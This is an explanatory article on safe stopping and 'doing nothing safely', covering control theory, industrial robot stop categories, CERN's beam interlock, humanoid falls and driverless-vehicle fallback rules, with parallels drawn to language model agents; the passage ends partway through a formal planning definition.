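# Safe Inaction and Admissible Actions: From Robot Control to Language Model Agents

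## What it means for a machine or an agent to do nothing safely

A machine is capable of safe inaction if it can stop, or ignore a command, without anyone coming to harm. When something goes wrong, engineers of robots and driverless vehicles have long relied on halting the machine or blocking the action, and developers of language model agents now usually do the same. This works in some situations but causes accidents in others. Much of the engineering goes into identifying in advance when a halt would hurt someone, and preparing a safer response for those situations.

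A robot arm bolted to a factory floor can have brakes that clamp its joints when the power fails, so it stays where it is. If a car's computer stops sending commands at motorway speed, nothing looks wrong for a second or two, but the car crashes once the road bends or the traffic ahead slows. Inaction is dangerous for the car because the car and the traffic around it are already moving.

Inaction is therefore an action whenever the world keeps moving, and a designer has to judge it by its consequences. Some researchers in reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn from reward) build this into their models. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds a default "no-action" to the agent's options, so that the agent can weigh what will happen while it is still thinking. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) gives an example of what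 goes wrong when the consequences of inaction are ignored. Its method penalises an agent for side effects that would not have occurred under a no-op, an action with no external effect. If the agent is driving a car on a winding road, a no-op at any moment would lead to a crash. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent is not penalised for spilling it. "Keep following the road" would be a better definition of inaction for a car, but nobody has an equivalent that works for every task.

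### The control loop

Control engineers describe the arm and the car with the same loop. At time $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, which for the car includes its own position and speed and those of everything near it. The controller receives an observation $o_t$, which usually reveals only part of the state, and picks an action $a_t$. Ignoring chance, the next state is $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. For the arm with its brakes on, $f(s, \text{no-op}) = s$, but a car moving at 30 metres per second is 30 metres further down the road after one second of no-op.

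A language model agent runs this loop in text. Its core is a language model, a program trained to continue text. The model receives a task and writes a tool call, which is a structured request to, say, run a command or send an email. It can affect things only through these calls. A surrounding program, the harness, executes each call and returns the result as text. This result is the observation, and the model writes its next call based on the task and the record so far. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes this as $a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, \tau_t)$, where $x$ is the task, $\tau_t$ is the record of the first $t$ actions and observations, and $\pi$ is the agent's policy, which gives the probability of each possible next action. The tools can include a machine. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) describes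 an agent whose output "steer left" becomes a steering command for a car.

The failure set $F$ contains the states that count as harm. For a shopping assistant that must keep its user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living, an example from Pandya and colleagues, $F$ is every balance below that line. Being outside $F$ right now is not enough, though. A car at 30 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop. With a wall 60 metres ahead and no room to swerve, it has not hit anything yet, and it will hit the wall whatever the controller does. The safe set $\Omega$ leaves such states out, because it contains only the states from which some sequence of available actions avoids failure forever:

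$$\Omega = \{\, s_0 : \text{some policy keeps } s_t \notin F \text{ for all } t \ge 0 \,\}$$

(Usage varies. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, call everything outside $F$ the safe set, which would include the doomed car, and use "control-invariant" for a set that the controller can always stay inside.)

The admissible action set is then $A(s) = \{\, a : f(s,a) \in \Omega \,\}$, minus any actions the system's rules forbid. Doing nothing is safe exactly when the no-op is in $A(s)$. This is always true for the arm, but for the car it depends on the state and can change from one second to the next. Computing $\Omega$ for a real vehicle is a mathematical field of its own, and a language model agent has the added difficulty that it never sees the true state. Pandya and colleagues therefore define their safe set over the agent's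 internal representation of the world, so the guarantee is only as good as that representation. They also object to the usual guardrail for language models, which refuses outputs it classifies as unsafe. Refusing a steering command can cause a crash if the car is approaching an obstacle at speed.

### Four kinds of doing nothing

"Doing nothing" can mean at least four things in practice, so a designer who says "on error, do nothing" still has to choose one.

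The simplest way to do nothing is to send no command. A robot's motor controller that misses a radio packet can set the motor's input to zero until the next one arrives. The software equivalent is a tool call that never runs. In *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026), a design for supervising AI systems, if a safety check exceeds its time limit, the enforcement layer blocks a high-risk action but may let a low-risk one proceed, with logging and escalation. Sending nothing can still affect the rest of a system. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* that when a component that should always be active goes silent, the silence carries information. The parts around it may react.

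The machine can also hold the last command. A motor controller that misses a packet repeats the previous value, so a wheel that was turning keeps turning. In software this tends to happen without anyone choosing it. If an agent sets up a weekly payment and then stops acting, the payments continue.

Schenato (2009), in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, compared these two defaults for linear systems, $x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k$, in which the network drops each command with a fixed probability and the actuator then applies either $u_k = 0$ or $u_k = u_{k-1}$. Neither is better in general, even for a system with a single variable; the answer depends on the loss rate and on how heavily error is weighted against control effort. The comparison uses the long-run average of weighted error and effort, which is not the same as safety. Holding looks better during a correction, when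 the right input is probably close to the previous one, and zeroing looks better once the system has settled and the ideal input tends to zero. Once an unstable system's loss rate reaches a certain limit, no linear feedback rule stabilises it under either policy. For a quantity that doubles at every step when left alone, Schenato's formula puts that limit at one lost command in four. The same choice arises when the controller's own computation is late. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) separates two decisions in that case: whether to kill the late computation or let it run on, and whether the actuator should hold or go to zero in the meantime.

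A stopping manoeuvre is a sequence of actions, so something has to carry it out. *Realtime Global Optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver* (Duerr, Ziehn and colleagues, 2024) considers a car that can stop after a total electronic failure. While the electronics still function, a planner keeps loading a suitable emergency stop into a hydraulic or mechanical system. After the failure, that system executes the last preset "blindly", so it cannot adapt to anything that happens after the electronics fail. A software agent's stopping manoeuvre might consist of undoing a half-finished database change and releasing the lock on the table before the process ends.

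Finally, the machine can hand over to a person. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, discuss a driverless car that reaches a construction site it cannot handle and calls a remote operator, who guides it through. Similarly, a software agent can ask its user to approve a purchase and wait. But the person may not answer, or the connection may degrade. If it degrades halfway through the construction site, neither the operator nor the automated system can stop the car properly, because the operator cannot control it well and the system is outside the conditions it was designed for. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) lists the requirement that, if the transfer to a human fails, the robot must take measures to remain in a safe state, including alerting the operator. A handover therefore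 needs another kind of inaction to fall back on, such as sending no command while the agent waits for approval.

### Rules that waiting can break

Many rules for machines and agents forbid something, such as paying more than a cap or entering a fenced area. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property if every violation happens at a definite moment and nothing afterwards can repair it. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, gives the example of a program that must not send messages after it has read a file. Once the record of its steps contains a read followed by a send, the record violates the rule however it continues. Removing behaviour therefore never breaks a safety property, and a monitor that blocked every step would comply, though it would make the program useless. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this to agents' tool calls, using a model that ignores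 the delay caused by a block.

An obligation requires that something be done, such as "reply to the customer eventually." No one can ever point to a moment when the agent violated this obligation, because however long the customer has waited, the agent could still reply tomorrow. Theorists call this a liveness property. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) restates Alpern and Schneider's definition, under which any finite record can be extended into one that satisfies the property.

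A deadline changes that. Suppose the rule is "reply within 24 hours" and a message arrives at nine on Monday morning. An agent that does nothing complies with the rule all Monday and all night, and breaks it at nine on Tuesday without having taken any action. Formally the rule has become a safety property. (Schneider makes the same observation about access to a shared resource: "nobody waits forever" is not a safety property, while a maximum waiting time is.) Yet blocking cannot enforce it. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, explain why by separating the events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. Compare two of their rules:

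- After a failure, no login for at least three time units. A monitor can enforce this one by refusing logins until enough ticks have passed.
- Every request must be followed by a delivery within three time units. After a request and three ticks the record still complies, so the monitor has to accept it. Then comes the fourth tick, which the monitor cannot refuse, and the rule is broken.

In control-loop terms, the failure set now contains every state in which the deadline has passed without a reply. If writing and sending a reply takes ten minutes, a no-op is admissible only if it ends by ten to nine. After that, the agent is like the car 60 metres from the wall: it hasn't broken a rule yet, but it can no longer avoid breaking one.

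Feng and colleagues measured how often coding agents fail by omission, using SusVibes, a benchmark that tests the function and the security of code separately. Among GLM-5.3 runs whose code passed the functional tests, 56.92% left a safety-critical obligation unfulfilled and 30.00% contained a forbidden action. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.60% and 33.52%. Another language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, assigned the labels. The exact split deserves some caution, because whether a failure counts as a bad act or an omission depends partly on how it is described. In one run, the agent added a "remember me" option to a backup program's login but never wrote the server-side check that rejects expired sessions, so old session cookies kept working. This could also be described as writing an insecure login. Still, a guard that checks only for forbidden steps would have found nothing to block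 in that run. Guards that check for omissions are not yet good at finding them. Of 14 models that Feng and colleagues tested on a separate set of 240 recorded runs, the best found 48.97% of the unfulfilled obligations.

### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

Engineers have a separate vocabulary for what a machine does when one of its parts breaks, but they use it loosely. Stolte and colleagues reviewed the automotive literature and found the definitions partly contradictory. They proposed a new set based on whether the system is in a safe state (one that poses no unreasonable risk) and whether it still provides its specified function, at full (nominal) or reduced performance.

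| Term | Fault present | Specified function | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | no | at least nominal performance | yes |
| Fail-operational | yes | at least nominal performance | yes |
| Fail-degraded | yes | below nominal performance | yes |
| Fail-safe | yes | ceases | yes |
| Fail-unsafe | yes | with or without | no |

A combustion engine's limp-home mode, which lets the driver finish a trip at reduced speed, is fail-degraded. The terms apply to a system under a particular combination of faults, so a car can be fail-operational for one broken sensor and fail-unsafe for two. They also depend on where one draws the system's boundary. Suppose a car steers by wire with two electric motors, and a fault leaves one producing no torque. That motor is fail-safe because it has stopped without hindering the other. It can safely do nothing because the other motor keeps steering the car.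 The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the working motor can supply the full required torque, and fail-degraded if it can supply only part of it but still enough to drive safely.

Others use "fail-operational" less strictly. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Fritzsch and Hellhake, 2021) says that a car with a supervising driver may go silent on failure, because the driver is the backup. It calls a more highly automated car fail-operational because the car has to keep operating while it brings itself to a safe state. Stolte and colleagues would call that same car fail-safe because it abandons its trip, even though some of its parts must keep working to get it to the roadside.

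A stopped car is not necessarily safe. When a driverless vehicle cannot finish its trip, the state it ends up in is called a minimal risk condition (or, in newer texts, a mitigated risk condition). The standard SAE J3016 defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" meant to reduce the risk of a crash. Stolte and colleagues distinguish it from a safe state, because it may be less risky than driving on and still exceed the risk that society accepts. Brettin and colleagues simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They report that this fallback can count as unsafe under their assumptions about braking and reaction times.

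For a machine with a narrow job, stopping can be enough. *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* (2017) concerns an unmanned protective vehicle that normally operates on the hard shoulder of a motorway, where a mode called Safe Halt could serve as the safe state. That made the project feasible. A vehicle that has to do more can get into situations with no obvious safe state.

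Killing a language model agent's process ends its function, which is half of what fail-safe means, but the other half depends on what the agent has left behind. In one scenario that Feng and colleagues wrote to train their guard, an agent restores missing invoices from an encrypted backup, which it must first decrypt into a temporary file. Another job under the same operating-system account could read that file. If someone halts the agent between the decryption and the clean-up, customers' financial records stay exposed until somebody deletes the file.

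## How industrial and legged robots are stopped

A robot arm can also stop partway through a task, such as with a heavy casting hanging from its gripper. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three ways of stopping, which have different effects on the casting. All three leave the arm standing where it stopped. A robot that has to balance may fall when it stops, and engineers are still working out how to stop one.

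### The three stop categories

Suppose an arm is swinging a 20-kilogram casting sideways at one metre per second when it has to stop.

A category 0 stop cuts power to the machine's motors at once. Schneider Electric, in a guide to emergency stops, calls this an "uncontrolled stop", because nothing steers the arm and it coasts until its brakes grip. These brakes are usually spring-loaded and need electricity to stay open. Each joint slows at its own rate, so the casting leaves its planned path, and the jolt strains the gears and the grip. A gripper that holds with a vacuum or an electromagnet can drop the casting if its supply is cut along with the motors'. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the US workplace safety agency's technical manual, also warns that a burst line on a hydraulic machine can lose pressure and let an arm drop on a worker.

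In a category 1 stop, the motors brake the arm under power, and the power goes off once the arm has stopped. The casting can stay on its path and come to rest gently, after which the mechanical brakes carry the weight. This takes longer than clamping the brakes does in the best case, and it relies on the control system to do the braking. Schneider Electric warns users of its drives to keep everyone out of the area until the axis has stopped moving.

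In a category 2 stop, the motors brake the arm and then hold it in position under power. The load doesn't sag and the arm can resume immediately, but a fault in the motor control could set it moving again. For this reason, wenglor's *Stop Category*, a sensor manufacturer's definition of the terms, rules out category 2 for stopping in danger. That is correct for emergency stops, but for stops triggered by sensors, the 2011 robot standard, ISO 10218-1, allowed an arm to stay under power beside a person if a safety-rated monitor checked that it stood still. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) lists this "safety-rated monitored stop" as one of the four modes of human–robot collaboration in the standards.

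A second standard, IEC 61800-5-2, defines matching functions inside the drive, the electronics that feed a motor.

| Stop category | Motors while stopping | Motors afterwards | Drive function | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | off | off | safe torque off | the arm coasts off its path until the brakes grip |
| 1 | braking | off | safe stop 1 | the braking can fail before the power goes off |
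| 2 | braking | holding position | safe stop 2 | a later fault can move the arm |

Safe torque off prevents the drive from turning the motor but does not brake or hold it, so a joint that carries weight also needs a mechanical brake. Safe stop 1 has two versions, which SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* label SS1-r and SS1-t. SS1-r monitors the motor's deceleration. SS1-t removes the torque after a fixed delay, whether or not the motor has slowed, so if braking fails, the worst result is a late category 0 stop.

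### Emergency stops, protective stops and resets

A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button. A protective stop comes from a sensor, such as a light curtain across the entrance to the robot's cell or a pressure-sensitive mat on the floor. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot cell to have both, independent of each other, and each has to stop all the robot's motion and any other hazard in the cell.

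The protective stop handles routine stopping. An emergency stop depends on somebody noticing the danger, being within reach of a button and having time to press it. Safety engineers class the emergency stop as a complementary measure, and OSHA's manual advises against using such measures as the main protection for any risk rated medium or higher.

Sensors cannot guard every task. A programmer teaching an arm a new path has to stand next to it, where a light curtain would keep stopping it. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, from ABB's manual for its IRC5 robot controller, therefore distinguishes protective stops that act only in automatic mode from those that also act in manual mode. Either kind produces a category 0 or category 1 stop. In manual mode the programmer relies on low speed, which OSHA's manual puts at less than 250 millimetres per second, and on an enabling device, a hand-held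 switch with three positions. The arm can move only while the programmer holds the switch in the middle position. It stops if the programmer lets go or squeezes hard, because a startled person may do either.

After any of these stops, somebody has to decide that the machine may start again. Suppose a worker walks through the light curtain to clear a jam. The arm stops, but once the worker is past the curtain, it is clear again. If a clear curtain were enough to restart the arm, it would start with the worker inside the cell. Cells therefore usually have a reset button outside, at a spot with a view of the whole cell. Pressing it only allows a start, which takes a separate command. An emergency stop button likewise stays down until someone deliberately releases it. iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a summary of the 2025 robot standard, includes protection from unexpected start-up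 among its topics.

Robots whose sensors continuously watch the whole area are an exception. They may resume by themselves once the person has moved far enough away, because the sensors would detect anyone still there.

### Running only while a permit is present

An ordinary stop command can't reach the robot if the cable breaks. An enabling switch avoids this problem by sending a continuous "permit" signal, and the robot stops when it no longer receives the signal. A broken cable, a flat battery in the hand-held unit or a released switch will therefore stop the robot.

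A computer can freeze with its output still switched on, so engineers add a watchdog timer, a small circuit that counts down from, say, 100 milliseconds. Working software resets the count on every cycle. If the software hangs, the count reaches zero and the circuit withdraws the permit. In 100 milliseconds, a robot moving at one metre per second travels ten centimetres. The watchdog doesn't check whether the software's decisions are sensible, so a program that calculates the wrong path but resets the count on time keeps its permit.

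CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, uses permit logic on a much larger scale at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), where proton beams with hundreds of megajoules of energy circulate in a ring 26.7 kilometres long. Schmidt (2016), in *Machine Protection and Interlock Systems for Circular Machines*, worked out what happens when the power supply of certain magnets near the experiments trips, for example in a thunderstorm. The beam drifts by one standard deviation of its own width in about 0.7 milliseconds, and by fourteen in ten milliseconds. The collimators, blocks that catch stray particles, stand only about six standard deviations from the centre, and the beam would destroy them. The protection system therefore has to detect the fault and remove the beam in less than a millisecond.

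*The CERN Beam Interlock System*, by Puccio, Castañeda Serra and colleagues, describes the mechanism as of 2010. About 20 subsystems, including the beam-loss monitors and the magnets' power supplies, send permits to 17 controllers around the ring. (Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, gives 16.) Each controller combines its inputs with a logical AND, so a single missing permit is enough to stop the beam. While all permits are present, a signal of about 10 megahertz runs through optical loops around the ring. Any controller can interrupt this signal, and its loss triggers the beam dump. An oscillating signal helps because a short circuit can imitate a steady voltage much more easily than a particular frequency. Each beam has two loops running in opposite directions, so an interruption anywhere on the ring has a short path to the dump system. According to *Machine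 Protection and Operation for LHC* (2016), the dump can take up to about three turns of the beam, or 270 microseconds. That leaves roughly 0.7 milliseconds to detect the fault.

Stopping this beam safely requires fast "kicker" magnets to push it out of the ring and into a block built to absorb it. If the power were cut instead, the magnets would lose their field and the protons would hit the machine. The safe response to a missing permit is therefore an action that can itself fail. *LHC Beam Interlock System* (Puccio, 2004) requires that every failure of the interlock system withdraw the permit, and that the dump system report that it is armed before any beam enters the ring. If a kicker magnet misfires, as Schmidt points out, no dump can correct the beam in time, and only absorbers placed in its path can protect the machine.

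The interlock errs heavily on the side of stopping. Puccio and colleagues calculated a probability of $9.1 \times 10^{-4}$ per hour for a false dump, or about one in 1,100 hours of operation, and $3.3 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour for a missed dump, or one in roughly 35,000 years. These are estimates from an analysis of component failures, but early experience was encouraging. An older CERN accelerator had used the same system since 2006 without a false dump. The imbalance makes sense because a false dump loses the physicists little time. By Schmidt's figures, refilling the ring takes about ten minutes and bringing the beams up to full energy another twenty.

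Permit logic can still fail if a safeguard stops working while its permit stays on. Sakharov's example is a beam-loss monitor that stops detecting losses without warning. To guard against this, the LHC tests the monitors and withdraws the permit when they have certain faults. Software also checks the interlock before each fill and after every emergency dump before operation continues, which amounts to a deliberate reset backed by evidence. Operators can bypass about half of the permits during tests with a weak beam, but the bypass ends automatically once the beam is strong enough to do damage.

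A language model agent can work under the same rule if its harness executes a tool call only while a permit is current. If the supervisor crashed, the permit would expire and the harness would execute no further calls.

### How far away a person has to be

A protective stop must start early enough to finish before the robot reaches anyone. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share their space with people, turns this into a minimum distance. As Himmelsbach and colleagues give it, the protective separation distance at time $t_0$ is

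$$S_p(t_0) = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

$S_h$ is how far the person can walk while the robot reacts and brakes, $S_r$ is how far the robot travels before it begins to brake, and $S_s$ is its braking distance. $C$ is how far a hand or an arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

With a reaction time $T_r$ and a stopping time $T_s$, a person walking at the standard's assumed 1.6 metres per second covers

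$$S_h = 1.6\,(T_r + T_s)$$

and a robot moving at speed $v_r$ covers $S_r = v_r T_r$ before it brakes.

Take a robot that moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes in 0.4 seconds. If it slows down evenly, its braking distance is half of $1 \times 0.4$, or 0.2 metres. Let the three allowances add up to 0.3 metres. Then

$$S_p = 1.6 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.4 \text{ metres}$$

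The person walks 0.8 metres of this distance, which is farther than the robot moves. Stopping the robot faster therefore reduces the required distance by more than the saving in braking distance, because the person also walks less far before the robot stops. If the robot moves at half the speed and brakes equally hard, it stops in 0.2 seconds and 0.05 metres, and the required distance falls to 0.88 metres. ISO/TS 15066 allows designers to recalculate the distance continuously from the current speeds, or to fix it once for the worst case.

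The formula defines a safe set by assuming the worst case, in which the robot and the person are heading straight for each other and the person doesn't stop. But it also assumes that the person doesn't run. Someone running at 4 metres per second would cover 2 metres in the half second that the robot needs to stop, so 1.4 metres would not be enough.

Sensors usually can't tell a person from a delivery cart, so a robot slows down for both. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose letting robots keep a smaller distance from machines, where a collision would only cost money, and using thermal cameras to tell machines from people. In their measurements, the cameras detected people up to 4 metres away. But clothing, helmets and goggles weaken the heat signal, and the robot would keep only the smaller distance from a person the cameras missed. It would be safer to apply permit logic here too and treat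 every object as a person until the robot has positively identified it as a machine.

ISO/TS 15066 was a supplement to the main robot standard, ISO 10218. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 absorbed the supplement's material on collaborative applications, including speed and separation monitoring, so the distance requirement is now part of the main standard. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, reports that the European Union listed both parts of the new edition as harmonised standards under its Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. A machine built to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

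### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Everything so far applies to machines that can stand still without power. A two-legged humanoid robot stays upright by constantly pushing against the floor, so it collapses if a category 0 stop makes its joints go limp. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, gives the average weight and height of current models as 66 kilograms and 163 centimetres. It warns that such a robot could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person underneath it.

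There is very little time to prevent a fall. We can model the robot as a rigid pole pivoting at the feet, with its mass at a height of $l = 0.9$ metres. A small lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 every $\sqrt{l/g} \approx 0.3$ seconds, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A pole that starts at rest with a lean of one degree passes 45 degrees after roughly a second and a half. A real robot would fall sooner if its knees went limp.

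In the June 2025 MIT Technology Review article "Why humanoid robots need their own safety rules", Aaron Prather, who led the study group, said that the red button that cuts a traditional robot's power is unsuitable for a humanoid, because the robot would fall and the fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. According to the same article, Agility Robotics was introducing a feature on its humanoid, Digit, that would slow the robot gradually instead of cutting its power at once. More complete proposals would have the robot put down its load and kneel, or lower itself to the floor in some other controlled way, before the power goes off.

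This is a category 1 stop with a much longer and more difficult braking phase. An arm only has to slow its joints, and if that goes wrong, the brakes still clamp. A humanoid needs working balance sensors, motors, software and a charged battery until it has finished kneeling, so it can't kneel if the fault that triggered the stop is in one of those. A missing permit therefore has to start a manoeuvre, as it does at the LHC, and the manoeuvre should depend as little as possible on the parts that may have failed. CERN's rule about arming the dump system suggests preventing a humanoid from standing up until it has checked its reserve power and the controller that would bring it down.

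The longer stop also pushes people further away. Suppose a humanoid walking at 1 metre per second needs two seconds to slow down and kneel, and covers half a metre in the process. With the reaction time and allowances from the earlier example, the separation distance becomes

$$1.6 \times 2.1 + 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.3 \approx 4.3 \text{ metres}$$

That is about three times the distance for the arm. If the robot might still topple at the end of the stop, the distance must also include its height. Few workplaces could keep everyone that far from a robot sold to work among people.

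False alarms also do more harm. The LHC can tolerate an unnecessary stop, but each unnecessary stop of a humanoid risks a fall, or at least leaves the robot on its knees in a walkway, so a designer can't simply set the sensors to trigger more easily. The best response also depends on the robot's state at that moment. Locking the joints may be safe for a four-legged robot standing still, but not for a two-legged one in mid-stride.

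Existing standards don't cover these machines. BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, the British standards body's notice of a proposed new standard, explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for service robots, ISO 13482, doesn't apply in industry. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to close this gap. Its draft covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have any number of legs, wheels and arms. A planned second part will cover integrating such robots into workplaces.

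The text was a working draft in June 2025, according to *ISO/WD 25785-1*, an entry in the catalogue of the Serbian standards institute (ISS). By June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation among the committee's members. Drafts at this stage can still change a good deal, and the wider vote by national standards bodies comes later. Manufacturers strongly influence the work. Sethi's *Safety in Motion* names three leaders of the US delegation, including one who works for Boston Dynamics and the project leader, who works for Agility Robotics. These two know the machines better than almost anyone, but their employers also have to sell robots that meet the standard's requirements.

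ISO's abstract for the standard doesn't prescribe kneeling or any other way of stopping. According to the abstract, the standard applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it doesn't cover the toddlers and elderly people in the study group's warning.

Evidence on how well the alternatives work is thin. Roboticists have experimented with controlled falls for more than two decades, but largely to protect the robot, and a fall that does so may still injure someone standing next to it. The description of Agility's gradual slowdown comes from the manufacturer itself. Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a set of slides on the study group's report, calls for new test methods for stability and fall behaviour. Until such tests exist, factories have no common measure for comparing how different robots go down.

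## How driverless vehicles come to a safe stop

Cutting the power to a driverless car at speed is about as dangerous as doing so to a humanoid robot in mid-stride. The car has to steer and brake to a stop, sometimes with the equipment whose failure ended the trip. It then has to stay there, among moving traffic, until someone gets it moving again or takes it away.

### Minimal and mitigated risk conditions

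SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a driverless vehicle reaches when it comes to a safe stop. In the wording that Brettin and colleagues quote, either a user or the automated system may bring the vehicle to this condition when the trip cannot or should not be finished. The definition doesn't specify where the car has to stop or how much risk may remain. The European Union's rules add little to it, because they describe the manoeuvre as "stopping the vehicle in a safe condition" and then equate the safe condition with the minimal risk condition.

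The United Nations' vehicle regulators use a more modest term for a safe stop, "mitigated risk condition". A car that stops in its lane because a sensor is broken has mitigated the risk of driving on, even if a better driver would have found a safer spot. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the regulators' World Forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026.

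The rules come in two versions with different legal force. A UN Regulation binds the places that apply it, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A global technical regulation is a template that the United States, China and Canada can choose to turn into domestic law. The binding version, Regulation No. 185, is not in force yet. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the treaty's parties on 30 July 2026 and will count it as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of them object.

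The rules determine when a car must fall back to a mitigated risk condition, but they don't specify the manoeuvre or the final position. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, an entry in a database of regulatory papers, summarises proposed guidance on the final position. The car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and possibly its hazard lights. It could stop in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot.

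A British paper of September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists five reasons for a fallback: collisions, faults, a remote command that disables the system, a failed handover to a person, and an exit from the operational design domain. That domain is the roads, weather and other conditions the manufacturer designed the system for.

A handover is possible only in what the rules call an ADSF-1 system, which relies on a "fallback user" in the car. If such a car approaches snow it can't handle on a motorway, it prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over. If nobody is available or the person doesn't respond, the car has to bring itself to a mitigated risk condition, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*. An ADSF-2 system has no fallback user, so it has to carry out every fallback itself.

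The wording for ADSF-1 may still leave a gap when there is too little time for a handover. If the snow starts in four seconds and the person needs ten to get ready, asking for a takeover gives control to someone who is not ready to drive. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed explicitly requiring the car to fall back in that case.

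Regulators also haven't settled whether the two kinds of system may stop differently. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from April, sought to correct a passage in the draft guidance that allowed ADSF-2 systems a lower standard. In SAE's view, both kinds, after leaving their operational design domain, must aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that a few days later, experts in the UN working group recommended dropping another passage on such differences because the group had not fully explored them. The experts preferred to leave the matter to the next phase.

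Nobody has defined a safe location either, and this affects what regulators will find out. Manufacturers have to report cases in which a car needed to reach a mitigated risk condition and failed. Another April proposal, SAE's *ADS* (2026), points out that the regulation requires no such report when the car reaches the condition but stops in an unsafe place, or when conflicts with other road users occur during the stop. For example, a car that stops just beyond a blind bend has reached the condition, so its manufacturer has no failure to report under this requirement, even if other drivers have to swerve around the car.

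The working group responded in July by removing the provisions about stop location from the guidance. It agreed to return later to cases in which the location might have contributed to a collision. In February, Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, had asked the US road safety agency for crash reports to state whether the car had initiated a minimal risk condition and whether it had used remote help. This information would let investigators connect a crash to a stop, but it would not reveal bad stops that didn't result in a crash.

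### What each stopping place requires

Stopping in the lane is the least demanding option for a damaged car. The car needs brakes and, if the road bends, steering and some knowledge of where the lane goes. But it stops where following drivers expect moving traffic.

Experts disagree about whether stopping in lane counts as achieving a minimal risk condition. J3016 gives it as an example of "failure mitigation", which it distinguishes from achieving that condition, while the proposed UN guidance lists the lane among the acceptable end positions. Brettin and colleagues take a middle position, holding that a manoeuvre that stops the car without analysing its surroundings is not a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it ends well. A car that has lost its sensors can still stop in its lane, but it cannot assess whether doing so minimises risk.

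Pulling over to the shoulder gets the car out of traffic, but more of its systems have to keep working than if it stopped in its lane. It must detect what is beside and behind it, find a stretch of shoulder that is wide enough and empty, and steer there. Suppose the car is on a three-lane motorway, in the lane farthest from the shoulder. At 30 metres per second, with five seconds for each of two lane changes, it travels 300 metres before it begins to move onto the shoulder. Its sensors, steering and power supply have to last that long, and other drivers have to let it through.

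Driving to a parking spot or the next exit may take several minutes, so the car has to be nearly intact. This option suits partial failures, such as the loss of one of two power supplies. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) describe proposals for a restricted operational design domain, in which a damaged car may continue under easier conditions, such as lower speeds. They found that existing rules don't specify how to handle partial failures.

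A car generally needs more working parts to reach a better stopping place, and a badly damaged car may have to stop in its lane. In September 2026, Canada proposed guidance that would require the system to select a mitigated risk condition as well as attempt to reach it. To choose well, the system needs accurate information about which of its parts still work, and a fault can corrupt that information too.

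The review of contingency planning by Zheng and colleagues puts the task formally. The car must reach a set of acceptable stopped states in finite time and satisfy its constraints on the way. Write $M$ for the acceptable stopped states, $F$ for the failure set and $f_d$ for the way the damaged car responds to commands. The planner then needs a finite time $T$ and a sequence of actions $a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}$ that the damaged car can still perform, such that

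$$s_{t+1} = f_d(s_t, a_t), \qquad s_t \notin F \ \text{ for } 0 \le t \le T, \qquad s_T \in M$$

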